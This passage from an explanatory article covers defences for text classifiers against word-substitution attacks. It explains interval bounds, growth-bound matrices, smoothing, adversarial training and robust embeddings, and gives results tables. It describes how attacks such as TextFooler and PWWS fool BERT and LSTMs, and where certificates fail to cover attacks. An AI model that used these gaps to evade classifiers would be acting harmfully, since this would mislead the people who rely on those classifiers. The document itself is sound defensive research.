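The worst score, −0.5, is still negative, so none of the six possible texts flips the label. The defender checked only five weights. For 100 words with eight neighbours each, the defender would check 900 weights instead of 10⁹⁵ texts.

This works because each word contributes the same amount whatever the other words are, so combining the worst choice for each word gives the worst possible score. Because this score is exact, the defender would have found an adversarial example if "funny" had another neighbour with a weight of +1.5, which would raise the worst score to +0.1.

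### Interval bound propagation

A neural network combines words, so the worst replacement for one word can depend on the others. Interval bound propagation, which Jia and colleagues adapted from image recognition, avoids searching for the worst combination. It computes a lowest and highest possible value for every number in the network:

1. For each word, take its vector and those of its neighbours, and record the lowest and highest value of each coordinate. These limits form a box that contains all the vectors.
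2. For a layer that computes a weighted sum a·x + b from inputs between l and u, the result lies between μ − r and μ + r, where μ = a·(l + u)/2 + b and r = |a|·(u − l)/2.
3. For a function that never decreases, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero, apply it to both ends of the interval. For a product of two numbers, as in an LSTM, multiply the ends in all four combinations and keep the lowest and highest results.
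4. At the output, check whether the correct label wins for every score within the limits. If so, the text is certified.

Every permitted text stays inside these intervals, so no permitted variant of a certified text can be an adversarial example. A text that fails the check may still be robust, because the intervals also include values that no real text produces.

### Why the bounds loosen with depth

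Suppose a word and its only neighbour have the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1). A unit that adds the two coordinates outputs 1 for either word. But the box lets each coordinate vary separately between 0 and 1, so the computed interval for the sum is 0 to 2.

If the next layer subtracts one such unit from an identical one, the true result is always 0, but the computed interval is −2 to 2. The intervals don't record which values occur together, so each layer can add to the error. If every layer doubled the width of the intervals, the 12 layers of the standard BERT model would make them 4,096 times as wide.

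*Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) reports that interval bounds gave no usable result on BERT, and attributes this to the bounds growing exponentially with depth. An LSTM has a similar problem because it takes one step per word, so the calculation for a long review passes through hundreds of steps.

Training can tighten the bounds considerably. Jia and colleagues minimise a mixture of the ordinary loss and the highest loss that the intervals allow:

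(1 − κ) · loss + κ · upper bound on the loss

Training starts with boxes that contain only the original word vectors and gradually expands them to full size. Starting at full size lowered a convolutional network's certified accuracy by five points.

They also pass the GloVe vectors through a trainable layer before drawing the boxes, so training can rearrange each group of neighbours to fit in a small box. Without this layer, none of their convolutional networks exceeded 52.2% certified accuracy on the reviews they used for tuning.

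### Certified and attacked accuracy in 2019

Jia and colleagues reported each classifier's accuracy after a genetic attack and its certified accuracy. Accuracy after the attack is an upper limit on true robust accuracy, because the attack can miss adversarial examples, and certified accuracy is a lower limit. They compared ordinary training with interval-bound training and with data augmentation, in which they added four randomly altered copies of each training text.

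| Texts | Classifier | Training | After the attack | Certified |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| IMDB | Convolutional network | ordinary | 7.9% | 0.1% |
| IMDB | Convolutional network | augmentation | 35.2% | 0.3% |
| IMDB | Convolutional network | interval bounds | 75.0% | 74.2% |
| IMDB | LSTM | ordinary | 6.9% | 0.0% |
| IMDB | LSTM | interval bounds | 64.7% | 63.0% |
| SNLI | Averaged word vectors | ordinary | 40.5% | 2.3% |
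| SNLI | Averaged word vectors | augmentation | 68.5% | 7.7% |
| SNLI | Averaged word vectors | interval bounds | 75.0% | 72.7% |

(The SNLI classifier actually sums the word vectors of each sentence instead of averaging them.)

The true robust accuracy on IMDB is between 74.2% and 75.0% for the convolutional network trained with interval bounds, but could be anywhere from 0.3% to 35.2% for the one trained with augmentation. Interval bounds are therefore of little use for measuring a classifier's robustness unless it was trained to keep them tight.

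The certified network was also less accurate on unaltered reviews, at 81% compared with 89% after ordinary training. On SNLI, accuracy fell from 83% to 79%. The network labelled only 86% of its training reviews correctly, and making it wider or deeper didn't solve the problem.

Once a network was trained, certifying 1,000 reviews took five seconds, while the genetic attack took over three hours. Each training pass over the data took two to four times as long as usual.

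The remaining failures also differed in how confident the network had been before the attack. The ordinarily trained network labelled a review starting "I've finally found a movie worse than" as negative, but switched to positive when "discovered" replaced "found". In 92% of its failures, it had been more than 70% confident in the right label before the attack, compared with 14% for the network trained with interval bounds. Most of the second network's failures were therefore on reviews it had already classified less confidently.

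### Limiting how steeply the output can change

Bouri and Saoud (2025), in *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP*, limit the network's derivatives instead of tracking intervals through every layer during training. Their growth bound matrix M has one entry for each pair of an output i and an input coordinate j, and the entry is at least as large as the derivative of i with respect to j can ever be. If a substitution moves coordinate j by δⱼ, then

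|Fᵢ(x′) − Fᵢ(x)| ≤ Σⱼ Mᵢⱼ |δⱼ|

For example, suppose a text has a score of −1.5 and two input coordinates, with matrix entries of 2 and 1. A substitution that moves the coordinates by 0.3 and 0.4 changes the score by at most 2 · 0.3 + 1 · 0.4 = 1.0, so the text stays negative.

The same inequality gives a lower limit on a text's maximal safe radius, the largest distance that its word vectors can move in any direction without changing the label. If no coordinate in the example moves by more than r, the score changes by at most 3r, so any shift below 0.5 is safe. A successful attack gives an upper limit, since the radius can't exceed the distance to an adversarial example. The radius doesn't depend on a list of neighbours, but it treats all directions alike, so it may exclude a distant synonym and include a nearby antonym.

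Bouri and Saoud add the sum of M's entries to the training loss to keep those entries small. They tested the method with convolutional networks and bidirectional LSTMs on IMDB and Yahoo texts. The table compares it with ordinary and interval-bound training.

| Texts | Classifier | Training | Unaltered | After PWWS | After Zang's swarm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| IMDB | Convolutional | ordinary | 89.7% | 0.6% | 1.4% |
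| IMDB | Convolutional | interval bounds | 81.7% | 75.9% | 75.9% |
| IMDB | Convolutional | growth matrix | 90.2% | 76.3% | 84.3% |
| IMDB | LSTM | interval bounds | 77.6% | 67.5% | 67.6% |
| IMDB | LSTM | growth matrix | 89.6% | 76.8% | 84.3% |
| Yahoo | Convolutional | interval bounds | 63.1% | 54.9% | 54.8% |
| Yahoo | Convolutional | growth matrix | 72.8% | 66.2% | 67.3% |
| Yahoo | LSTM | interval bounds | 54.3% | 47.3% | 47.0% |
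| Yahoo | LSTM | growth matrix | 73.0% | 67.0% | 68.6% |

The growth matrix apparently gives robustness without the usual loss of accuracy. Training the IMDB LSTM was also faster, taking 25 seconds per pass compared with almost five minutes for interval bounds.

But these figures aren't proofs. Bouri and Saoud call 84.3% the "certified robust accuracy" on IMDB, but it is the accuracy that remained after the swarm attack, and a different search might lower it. They don't report the share of texts for which the inequality proves that substitutions can't change the label. For the LSTM, they compute the matrix only for the last step in each direction, so a proof for a whole review would also have to combine bounds across all the earlier steps.

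### Adding a limit on curvature

The 2026 method by Bouri and colleagues, S-GBT, also limits the second derivatives, which measure how quickly the first ones change. If Tᵢⱼₖ limits the second derivative for coordinates j and k, their bound on the change in output i is

Σⱼ Mᵢⱼ |δⱼ| + ½ Σⱼₖ Tᵢⱼₖ |δⱼ| |δₖ|

For the same network, this bound cannot be tighter than the 2025 bound, because it adds a term that is never negative. The paper nevertheless claims that it gives tighter certified robustness. With one coordinate, M = 2, T = 4 and a shift of 0.5, the first term alone limits the change to 1.0, while the full formula gives a limit of 1.5. A second-order bound could be tighter if it used the actual gradient at the text instead of M. With a gradient of 0.3, the limit would be 0.15 + 0.5 = 0.65.

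Training with the extra term might still make a network more robust. The convolutional network's accuracy on Yahoo after the swarm attack rose from 67.3% to 90.7%, which seems to be a large gain. But the same network labelled only 63.3% of unaltered texts correctly. Its accuracy after the attack can be higher than that because Bouri and colleagues attacked only texts that the classifier had already labelled correctly.

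Multiplying the two figures gives the approximate share of all texts that the classifier labels correctly after the attack:

| Texts | Classifier | Unaltered | After PWWS, as reported | After PWWS, all texts | After swarm, as reported | After swarm, all texts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| IMDB | Convolutional | 79.4% | 80.3% | 63.8% | 92.3% | 73.3% |
| IMDB | LSTM | 88.4% | 86.1% | 76.1% | 92.4% | 81.7% |
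| Yahoo | Convolutional | 63.3% | 88.6% | 56.1% | 90.7% | 57.4% |
| Yahoo | LSTM | 66.4% | 88.0% | 58.4% | 89.8% | 59.6% |

The 2025 figures appear to count all sampled texts. If they do, the newer method did worse than the growth matrix alone in all eight comparisons.

### Large pretrained models

Neither growth-bound method proves anything about a large pretrained model. Bouri and Saoud tested theirs with BERT on 500 IMDB reviews, where accuracy after TextFooler rose from 10.3% to 90.6% and accuracy on unaltered reviews stayed at 92.1%. But they used a frozen BERT to produce the word vectors and derived bounds only for the smaller classifier on top. Replacing one word also changes the vectors BERT gives the surrounding words, and the matrix doesn't limit how far those vectors move.

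The S-GBT bounds cover only LSTMs and convolutional networks, but the 2025 method also covers S4, a newer kind of network for long sequences. With growth bounds, S4 kept between 42.6% and 52.6% accuracy on IMDB after three attacks, much less than the other two architectures did.

Randomised smoothing can certify larger models because it needs only their outputs. The defender makes many random variants of a text, classifies each one and takes a majority vote. If the majority is large enough, no permitted substitution can overturn it. The guarantee applies to the vote rather than to a single run of the model, and it usually holds only with high probability because the defender can only sample the variants.

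The random substitutions used in smoothing can make the classifier less accurate. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* reports that SAFER, a smoothing method from 2020, gained some robustness only with a drop in accuracy from 96% to 82%. The paper attributes the drop to SAFER's random substitutions, which link many unrelated words. It reports 76.45% certified accuracy on IMDB for its own method, 7.2 points above the next best.

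### Training on a cheap attack

Adversarial training is simpler, since it only adds altered texts to the training data. Alzantot tried it in 2018 and it failed to stop new attacks, but he used a single fixed batch of altered texts. In *Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models*, Yoo and Qi (2021) made the attack fast enough to repeat as the classifier changes.

Their attack, A2T, ranks each word by the size of the loss gradient with respect to its vector:

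Iᵢ = ‖∂J/∂eᵢ‖₁

A2T scores each word by summing the absolute values of its gradient's coordinates. One forward and one backward pass give the scores for every word. A2T then tries counter-fitted neighbours from a stored list and checks sentence similarity with a smaller encoder. Attacking 1,000 IMDB reviews took A2T 5,988 seconds and TextFooler 17,268. Switching TextFooler to gradient ranking cut its time to 8,760 seconds, so the ranking accounts for most of the saving.

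Yoo and Qi trained BERT normally for one pass over the data, then for three more passes, each adding new adversarial examples amounting to 20% of the training texts. The table gives each attack's success rate against BERT after ordinary training and after A2T training. The last row gives accuracy on unaltered texts.

| | IMDB | MR | Yelp | SNLI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A2T | 42.9% → 12.7% | 20.9% → 13.2% | 25.4% → 11.5% | 53.3% → 15.6% |
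| TextFooler | 85.0% → 66.0% | 91.6% → 90.6% | 55.9% → 57.9% | 97.5% → 92.2% |
| PWWS | 87.5% → 70.9% | 82.1% → 80.4% | 67.9% → 65.4% | 98.5% → 97.5% |
| Zang's swarm | 43.8% → 16.5% | 81.6% → 73.2% | 40.3% → 26.4% | 92.1% → 89.1% |
| Accuracy | 94.0% → 94.5% | 85.4% → 85.6% | 96.3% → 96.7% | 90.3% → 90.2% |

Training barely reduced accuracy and protected well against A2T itself. Some of the protection carried over to attacks that take their candidates from WordNet or HowNet, but TextFooler still succeeded on most texts from every data set. A2T's filters are stricter than TextFooler's, so BERT may never have been trained on the looser substitutions that TextFooler uses.

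Testing the retrained BERT only on old adversarial examples would have missed this weakness. The model correctly labelled 94.0% of the IMDB texts that TextFooler had altered to fool the ordinary BERT, but when Yoo and Qi ran TextFooler again on the retrained model, the attack succeeded 66.0% of the time.

They also tried taking candidates from a masked language model instead of counter-fitted vectors. This lowered accuracy on unaltered texts for all four data sets, for example from 90.3% to 87.9% on SNLI. They suspect that the model's candidates often change a text's meaning, so the training texts have the wrong labels.

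### Pulling synonyms together

*Robust Textual Embedding against Word-level Adversarial Attacks* changes the classifier's word vectors so that replacing a word with a synonym hardly changes the input. During training, it adds a penalty for each word w:

average distance to its synonyms − average distance to random words + α

Minimising this loss pulls synonyms together and pushes other words away. The second average counts any distance above α as α, so pushing random words further than α does not reduce the loss. The method chooses synonyms using the same limits as Alzantot's attack.

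These are the results for BERT, including Yelp-5, in which reviews have one of five labels:

| Texts | Unaltered | After PWWS | After Zang's swarm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| IMDB | 92.4% → 91.3% | 16.6% → 81.2% | 1.9% → 80.0% |
| Yelp-5 | 65.7% → 63.0% | 2.4% → 55.4% | 0.7% → 55.0% |
| Yahoo | 77.0% → 74.8% | 20.7% → 70.0% | 7.3% → 70.0% |

Robust training lowered ordinary accuracy by 1.1 to 2.7 points and increased the time per training pass on IMDB from 11 minutes to 12. BERT splits rare words into pieces, so the researchers first added whole words to its vocabulary, which grew from 30,522 entries to 59,734. When they extended it to 43,549 entries instead, accuracy on IMDB after the PWWS attack was only 64.7%.

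The method also compares well with growth bounds. Bouri and Saoud report the same figures as the earlier paper for the other defences, but leave out that paper's own method. With that method, a convolutional network kept 81.1% accuracy on IMDB after PWWS, compared with 76.3% for the growth matrix. On Yahoo, the growth matrix was ahead by about a point.

Giving all synonyms the same vector would be a simple way to make substitutions harmless, but it would make a sentiment classifier useless, because chains of neighbours connect words with opposite meanings. When Jia and colleagues grouped every word with its neighbours, then with its neighbours' neighbours, and so on, 19,122 of 50,000 words ended up in a single group that included "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible".

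Pushing other words away prevents most of this collapse. Without the push, accuracy on unaltered texts was at its lowest, probably because words with several senses pulled unrelated groups together. With it, the average distance from "substantial" was 0.0004 to one group of synonyms, 3.85 to a group related to another of its senses, and 6.69 to an unrelated group. The word is therefore well protected in the first sense but less so in the second.

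### What a guarantee leaves out

A certificate covers only the neighbours on the defender's list, which an attacker doesn't have to use. Bouri and Saoud criticise earlier certified defences for assuming that the defender knows the attacker's synonyms. In Jia's vocabulary, 24,389 of the 50,000 words had no neighbours at all, so the certificates hold only if an attacker leaves those words unchanged. The certificates also don't cover misspellings, inserted words or paraphrases.

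A certified method such as SAFER may give little protection against attacks other than the one it was certified against. In Bouri and Saoud's comparison, BERT with SAFER was 9.5% accurate on IMDB under TextFooler, slightly below the 10.3% for BERT with no defence. One likely reason is that TextFooler used replacements outside SAFER's list.

The lists also include invalid replacements, since most counter-fitted neighbours aren't synonyms. These don't weaken a certificate when they leave the correct label unchanged, because a classifier that keeps its prediction under every listed replacement also keeps it under the valid ones. But if a neighbour reverses the meaning, the certificate guarantees that the classifier will get the altered text wrong. Training on such neighbours also teaches the classifier to ignore differences that affect the correct label, which may explain part of the fall in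 accuracy from 89% to 81%.

Jia and colleagues reply that robustness to a known set of substitutions is "necessary (but not sufficient)" for a model that truly understands language. They suggest that interval bounds could in principle cover misspellings too, though each word would then have many more variants. This is a reasonable answer to the complaint about coverage. A certificate for a typical review rules out errors on 10³¹ texts, far too many to test individually.

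Their answer on invalid neighbours is weaker. They use a language model to remove substitutions that make the text much less probable, and cite the judgments of Alzantot's volunteers as evidence that the remaining substitutions preserve the label. But those volunteers judged reviews in which the attack had changed at most 20% of the words, while a certificate also covers texts in which every word with a permitted neighbour has changed. A stricter similarity limit would make proofs easier but exclude more valid synonyms from the guarantee.
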